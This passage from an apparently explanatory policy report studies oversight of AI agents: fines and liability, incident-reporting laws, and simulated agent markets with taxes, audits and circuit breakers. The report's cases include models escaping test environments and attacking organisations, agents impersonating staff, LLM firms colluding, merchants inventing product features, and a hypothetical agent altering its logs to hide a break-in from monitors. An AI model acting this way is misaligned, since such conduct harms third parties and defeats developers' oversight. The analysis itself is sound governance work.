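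Different baselines may explain part of the disagreement. Jankowitsch and colleagues found that prices reacted most strongly to downgrades during the crisis, and the "before" period in the Dimitrov study includes the crisis. Some of the later decline may therefore have been a return to normal, although Dimitrov and colleagues did adjust for economic conditions. The Act also changed several things at once, so neither study can separate the effect of heavier penalties from the effects of the other changes.

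Even accurate ratings can become less useful if liability makes analysts more cautious about using their judgement. *Do Rating Agencies Apply Standards Consistently?* found that companies with the same rating had more similar measurable characteristics after the Act. Ratings became more consistent but conveyed less information. An auditor of AI agents who faced heavy liability might similarly rely on a checklist, which would be easy to defend in court but miss new kinds of harm.

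One-sided penalties can make warnings useless. Suppose an auditor pays a penalty of 100 for clearing an agent that turns out to be harmful and nothing for a false alarm. Clearing an agent with a 2% chance of being harmful then costs the auditor 2 on average, and flagging it costs nothing. The auditor will flag every agent that carries any risk. If a false alarm costs 5, flagging the same agent costs 4.90 on average, so the auditor clears it. The auditor still flags an agent with a 10% chance of being harmful, because clearing it would cost 10 on average and flagging it only 4.50.

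### When a fine becomes a price

A fine can also change what people think will happen if they break a rule. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where teachers had to stay behind when parents came late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later, they removed it without explanation. The table gives the average number of late pickups per centre each week, calculated from the published data.

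| Centres | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often. A parent who feared a 2% chance of losing a place worth 1,000 shekels to the family would face an expected cost of 20 shekels. Learning that the worst outcome is a 10-shekel fine would halve that cost, and removing the fine wouldn't bring back the old fear. Another explanation is that parents came to see lateness as a service they could buy instead of an imposition on the teachers.

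The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted that the experiment had taken place as described. In criticism quoted by Econlib in 2005, he said that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) then reported a follow-up at ten centres, whose managers had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness rose again after the fine began, and this time it rose further once the fine ended. The increase was larger among families that had often been late before.

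The follow-up is a short note by the same researchers, so it isn't an independent replication. In later survey experiments, people said a fine would make them more punctual. They may behave differently in practice, but the result is a reason not to treat the day-care effect as a general law. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim it is one, and they expect that a very large fine would have stopped the lateness.

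The studies don't test honesty directly, because parents couldn't hide that they were late. But they suggest that a small, fixed fine for late or incomplete reports about AI agents could be risky. Owners who had feared losing access to the platform might learn that not reporting costs only a few hundred dollars. A platform could reduce that risk by announcing a small fine for the first late report and a suspension for repeated ones, so that owners don't think the fine is the worst that can happen.

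### What happens to companies that report AI incidents

AI developers already face a version of the owner's choice. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

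The Commission had asked both companies for more information in October because it found the documents they had disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. Any fine would punish a failure to control the risks, not the disclosure, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers incidents during testing. Still, a company deciding whether to disclose its next incident may face a deterrent much like the freeze in the model, because a voluntary account can lead to an investigation.

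The United States is also asking for more candour. In October the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance that calls for tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and a record of what the agents did. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a report showing what failed and what engineers knew is as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as it is for preventing the next incident.

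Reporting an incident late can also draw criticism. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. Such criticism gives developers a reason to monitor their agents more closely. But it also gives them a reason to stay silent if they find an old incident that nobody else has noticed.

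Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), by the research organisation GovAI, OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but Californian officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI recommends that governments require companies to report near misses, and that they test "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly.

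Each of these two proposals depends on the other. A near miss has no victim, so outsiders are unlikely to discover it. If the chance of discovery in the earlier model were 2%, concealing a near miss would cost a developer 2.4 on average, while reporting it would cost 30. A legal duty to report near misses would then achieve little unless reporting them cost developers almost nothing or regulators became much better at finding the ones developers hid.

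American aviation offers a partial model for encouraging honest reporting. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules. The FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within ten days, according to TinyFish. Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations and repeat offences aren't covered, so pilots can't use a report to excuse reckless flying. TinyFish contrasts this with SAFE, an AI alliance's reporting scheme, in which companies report incidents to the alliance itself and get no formal safe harbour for doing so.

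The aviation rule would need some changes for AI agents. An agent may deliberately get around a restriction without its owner intending it to, so a rule that excludes deliberate violations would leave it unclear whether the owner deserves protection. It would make more sense to base protection on what the owner did, such as whether they took the required precautions and kept the logs. It may also help to separate reporting for learning from reporting for assigning blame, since a technical warning to other developers doesn't have to establish who was at fault. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them are distinct tools, and that confusing them produces mechanisms that do none of these jobs well.

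*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes liability safe harbours and suggests a financial incentive: developers would pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. A developer that hid an incident without being caught would also get its deposit back, so the deposit deters concealment only to the extent that discovery is likely. In the earlier model, with a 10% audit rate and a full freeze, the owner would need to have 180 at stake on top of the existing fine to be deterred from concealment.

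Outside witnesses can make honesty much easier to enforce. In October 2026 the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task, and the agents tried to break into the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published detailed accounts on the same day, though no regulator required them to. In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) attributes this openness to each organisation's certainty that the other would publish, but concedes that both also had reputational reasons to be open.

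If Neely is right, voluntary reports will mostly cover incidents that someone outside the company could reveal. When an agent deletes its own logs inside a company's test system, no outsider could reveal it. Regulators therefore have the most to gain from protecting developers that report such cases.

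## What have experiments on AI agents shown so far?

Researchers have begun to test oversight mechanisms on simulated populations of agents. SWARM (Aiersilan and Savitt, April 2026) comes closest to testing a full set together, with a transaction tax, a circuit breaker, random audits and reputation decay in the same market. Most other experiments use agents that run on language models but test one mechanism at a time.

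### How SWARM scores a deal

Nobody in the simulated market can see directly whether a deal was beneficial or harmful. SWARM estimates this from a proxy score v, which runs from −1 to +1:

v = 0.4 × task progress + 0.2 × rework + 0.2 × checks + 0.2 × engagement.

The rework term is +1 if the work was right first time and falls to −0.4 after one round of corrections. The checks term falls in a similar way when a verifier rejects the work or flags misuse of a tool. Engagement is the change in the other party's involvement. A formula then converts the score into p, the chance that the deal was beneficial:

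p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v)).

Suppose a job scores 0.8 for progress, needs no rework, passes every check and leaves engagement unchanged. Then v is 0.72 and p is 81%. One round of rework would lower v to 0.44 and p to 71%.

Toxicity is the average of 1 − p over accepted deals. Since v can't exceed 1, p can't exceed 88%, so even a market of flawless deals would have a toxicity of 0.12. Aiersilan and Savitt put the average p for honest agents at 0.742, which corresponds to a toxicity of about 0.26. If toxicity starts at 0.30, removing every dishonest agent might therefore lower it by only 0.04, so small changes matter more than they seem to. (The honest average is a little doubtful, because the same table gives adversarial agents an average p of 0.098, which is lower than the formula allows.)

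For the agent that starts a deal, the payoff is

share of surplus − payment to the other party − governance costs − ρ × expected harm + reputation bonus.

Governance costs include taxes and fines, and ρ is the share of the harm to others that the agent has to pay for. The other party's payoff has the same form, except that this party receives the payment. Welfare is the sum of these payoffs, so tax revenue counts as a loss, and harm to outsiders is left out unless the agent is charged for it through ρ.

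### What the sweeps found

Aiersilan and Savitt varied one setting at a time and ran each version five times with different random numbers. The four sweeps below appear to start from their strict scenario, which has a 10% tax, a breaker threshold of 0.35, a 25% audit rate and a decay factor of 0.85. When a sweep uses one of these values, its results match the strict scenario's exactly, so the other instruments must have stayed on.

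| Instrument | Setting | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax | 0% | 0.294 | 136 |
| | 10% | 0.300 | 109 |
| | 30% | 0.313 | 72 |
| Breaker threshold | 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| | 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| | 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| | 0.65 or 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |
| Audit rate | 0% | 0.299 | 112 |
| | 50% | 0.300 | 107 |
| Reputation decay factor | 0.70 | 0.303 | 108 |
| | 1.00 (no decay) | 0.292 | 118 |

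In this sweep, raising the transaction tax from zero to 30% nearly halved welfare and slightly increased toxicity, although the SWARM project page lists less exploitation as the tax's benefit. The rise in toxicity is about twice the usual spread between runs, so it is probably not due to chance, but Aiersilan and Savitt don't explain it.

Audits made almost no difference, and a market with no audits at all did just as well as those with them. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that the penalties may be too weak, or that even a low audit rate may already deter as much as audits can. The second explanation doesn't fit the result from the market without audits.

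The circuit breaker had the largest effect. Thresholds of 0.65 and 0.80 gave identical results, so the breaker probably had no effect at either level. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 cut toxicity from 0.327 to 0.300 and welfare by 26%. A threshold of 0.20 gave the highest toxicity and lowest welfare in the sweep, probably because honest agents have an average toxicity of about 0.26, so the breaker would freeze many of them too. The best threshold could be anywhere between 0.20 and 0.50, since the sweep tried only one value in that range.

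Reputation worked best without decay. Decay lowered welfare partly because reputation scores add to payoffs, so lower scores reduce welfare. Aiersilan and Savitt think decay may demotivate agents that rely on accumulated trust, but the simulated agents follow fixed scripts and can't be demotivated. Past conduct also predicts future conduct unusually well in SWARM, because an honest agent stays honest for the whole simulation. Decay might be more useful on a platform where owners can replace the model behind an agent with a good record.

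### Did strict governance cost 40% of welfare for nothing?

The paper's main result is that strict governance cut welfare by 40% without improving safety. This result comes from comparing the strict scenario with an ungoverned baseline, but the two markets differ in more than their rules.

| | Baseline | Strict governance |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 3 | 3 |
| Other agents | 1 opportunistic, 1 deceptive | 2 opportunistic, 1 deceptive, 1 adversarial |
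| Gain from a good deal | 2 | 2.5 |
| Loss from a bad deal | 1 | 1.5 |
| Harm to others from a bad deal | 2 | 3 |
| Toxicity | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Welfare | 181 | 109 |

The strict market has two more agents that aren't honest than the baseline, so equal toxicity could mean that governance restrained a more dangerous population. The welfare comparison is also unreliable. At a toxicity of 0.3, the average deal creates a surplus of 1.1 in the baseline and 1.3 in the strict market, so the true welfare loss from governance could even be above 40%.

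The sweeps allow a rough comparison within the same population. Starting from the strict scenario, removing the tax raises welfare by 28, removing audits by 3, ending decay by 9 and loosening the breaker by 38. If these gains simply add up, the same agents without governance would have a welfare of about 187 and, by the same method, a toxicity of 0.312. Strict governance would then reduce welfare by 42% and toxicity by 4%, so the headline result would be about right on the welfare loss but slightly understate the reduction in toxicity.

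The same sums suggest that the breaker alone would leave toxicity at about 0.285 and welfare at about 149, both better than with the full stack. If so, adding the other three instruments to the breaker would make both worse. But adding the effects assumes that the instruments don't interact, when a test of a stack should find out whether they do. The paper reports no run with the breaker alone.

### Charging agents for the harm they do

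A separate sweep raised the externality charge, ρ, from 0 to 1. Welfare fell from 262 to −67, while toxicity stayed at 0.3150 throughout. (The 262 comes from a different setup than the baseline's 181.) The agents apparently made the same deals whatever the charge, so the charge only reduced their payoffs.

Welfare probably falls below zero because the top rate overcharges for harm. Each party to a deal pays a share ρ of the harm, so at ρ = 1 they together pay for it twice. The size of the fall fits this explanation. At a toxicity of 0.315, the average deal creates a surplus of about 1.06 and does harm of 0.63, so charging for the harm once would take about 60% of the surplus. Welfare fell by 126% of its starting value, roughly twice as much.

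A proper Pigouvian tax therefore corresponds to ρ = 0.5, where welfare is still 97. A government or platform could also spend the revenue. If welfare included the revenue and subtracted the harm, it would be about 97 at every rate, because the deals don't change. The sweep shows that a charge can't reduce harm when nobody reacts to it, but it doesn't show that charging for harm destroys a market.

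In a companion simulation, Aiersilan and Savitt let the standard for accepting deals adapt. At ρ = 1, the adaptive standard cut toxicity by 34% and raised welfare by 137% compared with a fixed one. Welfare also recovered substantially when agents could learn to improve their work after a rejection. The result is encouraging for combining pricing and screening, but it doesn't establish that the two reinforce each other, because the reported comparison doesn't include a better screen without any charge. Such a screen might have cut toxicity just as much.

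### Why one-at-a-time sweeps can't measure interactions

An experiment can show whether a tax helps or hinders a circuit breaker only if it tests both together, each alone, and neither. SWARM's sweeps report toxicity for three of these four conditions, with audits and decay also active.

| | Breaker at 0.35 | Breaker at 0.80 (not binding) |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0.294 | Not run |
| 10% tax | 0.300 | 0.327 |

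With the tax, tightening the breaker lowers toxicity by 0.027. If the missing result were 0.321, tightening the breaker would lower toxicity by the same amount without the tax. If it were 0.340, the reduction without the tax would be 0.046, which would mean that the tax weakens the breaker. If it were 0.310, the tax would make the breaker more effective. The published sweeps are compatible with all three values.

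Testing the missing combination would take little computing power, because the main experiments ran on a MacBook Air. The four sweeps cover 19 of the 900 combinations their settings allow, counting the strict scenario's own decay factor of 0.85.

The sweeps have other limitations that more runs would not fix. As Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge, their agents are largely rule-based and treat taxes, freezes and audits as accounting costs, so the sweeps can hardly measure deterrence. Toxicity, the measure of success, also relies on the same proxy score as several of the instruments, so an error in the score would distort both.

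A few of SWARM's agents do react. "Threshold dancers" aim for scores just inside the freeze limit, and a market with three of them had a toxicity of 0.353 and a welfare of 355. In another scenario, four of the eight agents were adversarial, and some of these behaved well for a while after a freeze before attacking again. Trading eventually stopped, yet toxicity was only 0.308, because the average includes only deals that took place.

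Aiersilan and Savitt also connected SWARM to language models. Agents running on Llama 3.1 8B made 305 proposals, eight times as many as scripted agents, with similar payoffs. GPT-4o Mini rejected about 73 of 80 trades in a market with deceptive agents. These tests show that SWARM can score language-model agents, but not how a tax or an audit changes what they do.

### Contracts, mediators and reputation

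*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four kinds of mechanism sustain cooperation among language models. Six models, each instructed to maximise its own points, played four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted to cheat. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone cheats and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Gains from cooperation achieved |
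|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 23% |
| Reputation, direct history only | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts with payments tied to actions | 80% |

The contracts are the closest of these to an externality tax, because they can make a player who cheats compensate the others. But the players propose and vote on the contracts, which don't protect anyone outside the game.

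Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which the models that earn more become more common. Agents then achieved at least 99% of the possible gains from cooperation with repeated play, mediators or contracts, but only 2% with no mechanism. They couldn't run this test for reputation. Competition between agents may therefore strengthen a well-designed mechanism.

Contracts did much worse in a more complicated market. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) reports an experiment in which 18 agents traded three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one good and needed the other two, and it could cheat by taking a partner's goods and sending nothing back. "Trolls" that always cheat joined after rounds 50, 100 and 150, until they made up 16 of 34 agents. The table shows the average utility of honest agents under eight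 conditions.

| Condition | Rounds 1–50, no trolls | Rounds 151–200, 16 trolls | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | +13% | 1,556 |
| Public scores and freedom to change partners | 339 | 336 | −1% | 1,352 |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 0% | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | −11% | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | +6% | 1,130 |
| Public scores only | 283 | 256 | −10% | 1,105 |
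| Complaints to a judge | 206 | 189 | −8% | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | −15% | 685 |

Ng and Shen rank the mechanisms by totals that combine how much each one harms honest agents with how well it protects them from trolls. Complaints and paid punishment were already far behind before the first troll arrived. Automatic fines and suspensions did no visible harm to honest agents in the first 50 rounds and left them 13% better off than communication alone in the last 50. This is the most favourable result here for anything like a combination of instruments, although Ng and Shen tested the fines and suspensions only together.

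Contracts worked poorly because agents needed a new one for every trade. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with communication only, and breached 21% of the contracts that came due. In *CoopEval*, players instead vote on one contract for the whole game. A safeguard that works well when used once may be too slow when agents need it thousands of times.

Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. They then attacked the mediator with language-model trolls, and the first attack raised honest agents' utility by 14%, although the trolls were instructed to do harm. Ng and Shen think these trolls made trades easier to find, but the increase could also be due to chance. If chance can shift a single run by 14%, the order of the middle five conditions means little. The mediator's 29% lead over communication alone is more convincing.

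The strongest attack lowered utility by 13%. Its trolls mentioned real trades and added accusations nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. Trades between honest agents fell by 28.5% in the 50 rounds after the first trolls arrived. A tamper-proof ledger would not stop this slander, because the trades the trolls mention really happened.

Ng and Shen list combinations of mechanisms as future work. One of their plots includes a run that adds reputation to the mediator, but they report no total for it.

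### When does a reputation score help?

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring an interaction. Its system, RepuNet, lets agents form opinions of each other, pass on gossip and choose whom to deal with again. Twenty agents played three games, five times each, with reputation and gossip switched on or off. The table gives the cooperation rate over the last five rounds.

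| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy-saving scheme | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Both | 93% | 85% | 98% |

Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20% without reputation, but that is true only when gossip is absent too.

If we count failure to cooperate as the harm, we can compare the combined effect of gossip and reputation with what we would expect if they acted independently. In the prisoner's dilemma, the harm rate was 91% with neither, 54% with gossip alone and 10% with reputation alone. If the two acted independently, the rate with both would be 0.54 × 0.10 / 0.91, or about 6%. The actual rate was 7%. In the other two games, the predicted rates with both were 17% and 4%, and the actual rates were 15% and 2%.

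Gossip and reputation therefore seem to overlap somewhat but work almost independently. But adding gossip to reputation gained only two to four percentage points, about as much as the results vary between runs, so gossip could also be redundant. Reputation alone works so well in these games that a second mechanism has little room to improve the results. This pair doesn't include a tax, an audit or a circuit breaker, but experimenters could test those in pairs in the same way.

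Reputation raised cooperation by 62 to 81 points in RepuNet, but it recovered only another 16 to 25% of the possible gains in *CoopEval* and seemed slightly harmful in Ng and Shen's market. One likely reason is that the agents had different ways to respond to a bad report. RepuNet's agents can drop a partner who cheats and look for another. In *CoopEval*, the game assigns partners at random, so an agent can respond to a bad reputation only by cheating in return. Ng and Shen's agents already remember how each partner has treated them, so a public score may add little. When they could also change partners, the total rose from 1,105 to 1,352. If this explanation is right, publishing scores on a platform that assigns tasks automatically will probably help little unless the assignment uses the scores.

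A good reputation can also weaken other checks. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI merchants that write their own product listings. Under competitive pressure, the merchants invented product features at rates of 63–80%, even when instructed to be honest. The platform can't check the products and sees only complaints. The researchers assume that customers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, and with their settings, a misled customer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with the lowest reputation as about one with the highest.

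Their remedy is to make the penalty grow with reputation:

penalty = c × (1 + 3.6r) × (complaint rate − 7.5%).

Here r is reputation, from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. Complaint rates below 7.5% carry no penalty, which protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. At a complaint rate of 17.5%, a seller with the lowest reputation would lose 0.10c and one with the highest would lose 0.46c. On all four models, this penalty worked better than the others Yang and colleagues tried. The 3.6 in the formula comes from an assumption about customers, and Yang and colleagues suggest using audit data to estimate this number. An audit could therefore help a platform decide how heavily to penalise its most trusted sellers.

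The penalty worked best when merchants also received a short note, shown only after their score had fallen, with an instruction to reconsider what might have lost them sales. Stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correction. Language-model agents may need help connecting a penalty with what they did, whereas standard models of taxes and fines assume that agents make this connection on their own.

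### Fines and suspensions in a market with two firms

The strongest evidence that a package of sanctions can change language models' behaviour comes from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026). In the study, two AI-run firms repeatedly choose how much of two products to make, and prices fall as total output rises. The firms can't communicate, but they can collude by each specialising in a different product.

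The researchers compared three versions of the market, with 90 runs of each. One had no rules against collusion, and another added a written ban to the agents' instructions. The third had a detector that looked for signs of collusion in public market data and a controller that imposed penalties:

1. A firm first gets a warning.
2. If the problem continues, it pays 35% of a round's profit, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum of $200.
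3. As a last resort, it can't produce anything for several rounds.

Firms could also earn credits for good behaviour that reduced their fines, and each firm could see the other's status.

| | No rules | Written ban | Detection and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion level (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The ban alone made no reliable difference, and collusion was worse under it when two firms ran on GPT-5 Mini. The penalties reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The detector uses fixed numerical rules rather than a language model, so it is unlikely to miss the same things the agents miss.

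The experiment doesn't show which parts of the package were necessary. The controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions, and it turned down 244 requests for a suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. Fines might have worked just as well without suspensions, or the threat of suspension might have made them effective. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried a small set of combinations while choosing their settings but don't report the results.

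The measure of success is also close to the detector's criteria, since both use market concentration and specialisation. Firms receive notices to diversify, but a firm could do so and still keep its total output low to hold prices up. Profits were 16% lower with penalties than with no rules, but fines account for some of that difference, so it is unclear how much customers would have gained.

*AgentCity* describes a pre-registered experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents that may provide a larger test. It combines deposits, reputation, automatic freezes and sanctions on human owners. Its stated aims are to study division of labour, rule-making by agents, alignment with owners and growth in scale, so even a clear success might not show what each instrument added. Ye and Steinhardt's comparison of checks with and without reliability scores remains more informative on that question.

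### How old the models are

None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, and the models in SWARM's live tests also date from 2024. Ng and Shen used DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. The firms in the collusion study ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are cheaper, faster models from 2025. The newest models in *CoopEval*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, are a year old, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.

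In *CoopEval*, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games even with no mechanism in place, while the newer models almost always cheated. With a mediator, GPT-4o got only 24% of the possible gains, while GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash got 76–87%. More capable agents may therefore do more damage in an unprotected market but respond better to good incentives. They would probably also be better at finding a breaker's threshold. SWARM's result on audits seems especially likely to change, since its scripted agents could not respond to the risk of a fine.

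## What happens when several laws and regulators cover the same AI agent?

Real AI agents fall under laws from several governments, and nobody is in charge of how those laws fit together, unlike in a simulated market, where one designer sets all the rules.

Three American states regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models (those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations). California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, as do parts of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

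According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), all three laws require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, and require every frontier developer to report "critical safety incidents". Only Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard, because developers will offer the same models across the country. A strict state therefore doesn't push risk into its neighbours, whereas it can under nested car standards.

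Federal oversight is looser. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to test general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers.

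### One incident, five offices

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, engineers at a large developer find strong evidence that one of its agents has broken into a supplier's computers. The agent also altered its own logs to hide the break-in from the developer's monitors. Nobody is injured, but the deception suggests a much higher risk of catastrophe, so the incident meets the definition in all three state laws.

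| Regime | Who must hear about it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | Thursday 4 February, 9 a.m. |
| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Thursday 4 February, 9 a.m. |
| EU | The Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| California | The Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 16 February |
| US pre-release framework | Nobody | None |
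| FTC | Nobody, unless it asks | None |

Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models have a firmer European deadline. The code gives them five days to first report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the report would be due by Saturday 6 February. If the agent posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states would also require the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

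A developer has to work to the 72-hour deadlines, and once it has written an account for Illinois, California's extra 12 days help little. But the reporting periods may not start at the same time. The Illinois period starts when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York's law mentions both that moment and the moment when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. California's period starts with "discovering" the incident. If the engineers suspected deception on Monday but confirmed it only on Friday, the Illinois report would be due on Thursday, before they were sure. All three laws allow the developer to amend its report later.

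No state accepts a report to another state as a substitute for its own. The repeated filings should add little work, because the states ask for nearly the same facts: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. The developer can send much the same text to every office. Legal exposure may be the larger burden, since each additional office that receives a report could open an investigation, which weakens the incentive to report candidly.

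A developer that reported to nobody would risk a fine of up to $1 million in each of the three states for a first violation. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the $3 million total is 0.03% of that revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $300 million, so it probably provides most of the deterrence for companies that sell in the EU.

### Three laws with the same gap

Suppose instead that an agent steals $50 million from businesses on a trading platform, without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer. The theft isn't a critical safety incident in any of the three states. They define the term the same way, and most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's threshold for a catastrophe is high, at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

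Having three state laws instead of one adds no protection against a harm that all three definitions leave out, which is a common-cause failure. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, so it might cover the theft. Similarly, OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face breach, but Californian officials considered it below their threshold.

California's first annual summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A low count could mean that developers had few incidents, that they hid some, or that the definition excluded most of them.

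Illinois's audits, by contrast, could make the other two laws more effective. California and New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but neither requires an independent check. In Illinois, the developer will have to post a redacted version of its auditor's report online. Since it will probably publish much the same framework for all three states, officials in California and New York could use that report as evidence.

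The audits have two weaknesses. First, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat, although the Illinois law forbids payments that depend on the result and financial ties between the two. Second, the developer writes the framework, and SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular standards for it, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out. A cautious developer may promise less if a broken promise can lead to fines in three states.

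### Replacing several rules with one

All three states would let a developer meet their reporting rules by following a suitable federal standard instead, but their terms differ:

- California requires reporting standards at least as strict as its own.
- New York requires the same, and also wants copies of the federal reports when the developer files them.
- Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits, a condition that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* finds in neither of the other laws.

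The standard can be a guidance document rather than a statute, so a state could designate voluntary federal guidance that is strict enough. A developer that chose to follow the guidance but fell short of it would then violate state law. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* notes that Illinois could end up enforcing federal requirements that the federal government declines to enforce.

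New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, days after President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation, according to the National Law Review. An executive order can't repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and California's SB 53 already provides that it gives way where federal law overrides it. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act, which moved some definitions closer to California's, in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

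States also remove overlap with local rules. California overrides rules that cities and counties adopted after 2024 on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, and Illinois reserves regulation of frontier models for the state.

The European Commission proposed its own simplification in November 2025. It would create a single entry point for incident reports required under several cybersecurity and data protection laws, which would reduce duplicate paperwork while keeping every law in place. It would also put the AI Office alone in charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, instead of having it share the job with national authorities. With only one regulator overseeing those systems, there would be no second authority to notice what the first missed.

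### Lawsuits as a second layer

People harmed by an agent may also be able to sue. Liability works somewhat like an externality tax that a company pays only after harm occurs, whereas safety rules apply beforehand. The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 why a society might want both. Companies usually know their own risks better than a regulator, which favours liability. But some can't afford to pay for a disaster, and others escape liability because victims can't prove who harmed them. Both problems are reasons to have safety rules as well.

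A simplified example shows how the two can work together. An accident with one company's agents would cost $50 million, and an accident with another's would cost $500 million. The regulator can't tell the companies apart. Each can choose from three levels of care:

- No special care costs nothing and leaves a 10% chance of an accident each year.
- Basic care costs $1 million and lowers the chance to 5%.
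- Thorough care costs $5 million and lowers it to 2%.

Victims win full compensation 30% of the time. At that rate, liability gives the riskier company enough reason to choose thorough care. The safer company does nothing, because basic care would reduce the compensation it expects to pay by only $750,000.

| Arrangement | Safer company's care | Riskier company's care | Expected harm ($ million) | Harm plus cost of care ($ million) |
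|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | None | 55 | 55 |
| Liability alone | None | Thorough | 15 | 20 |
| Rule requiring basic care | Basic | Basic | 27.5 | 29.5 |
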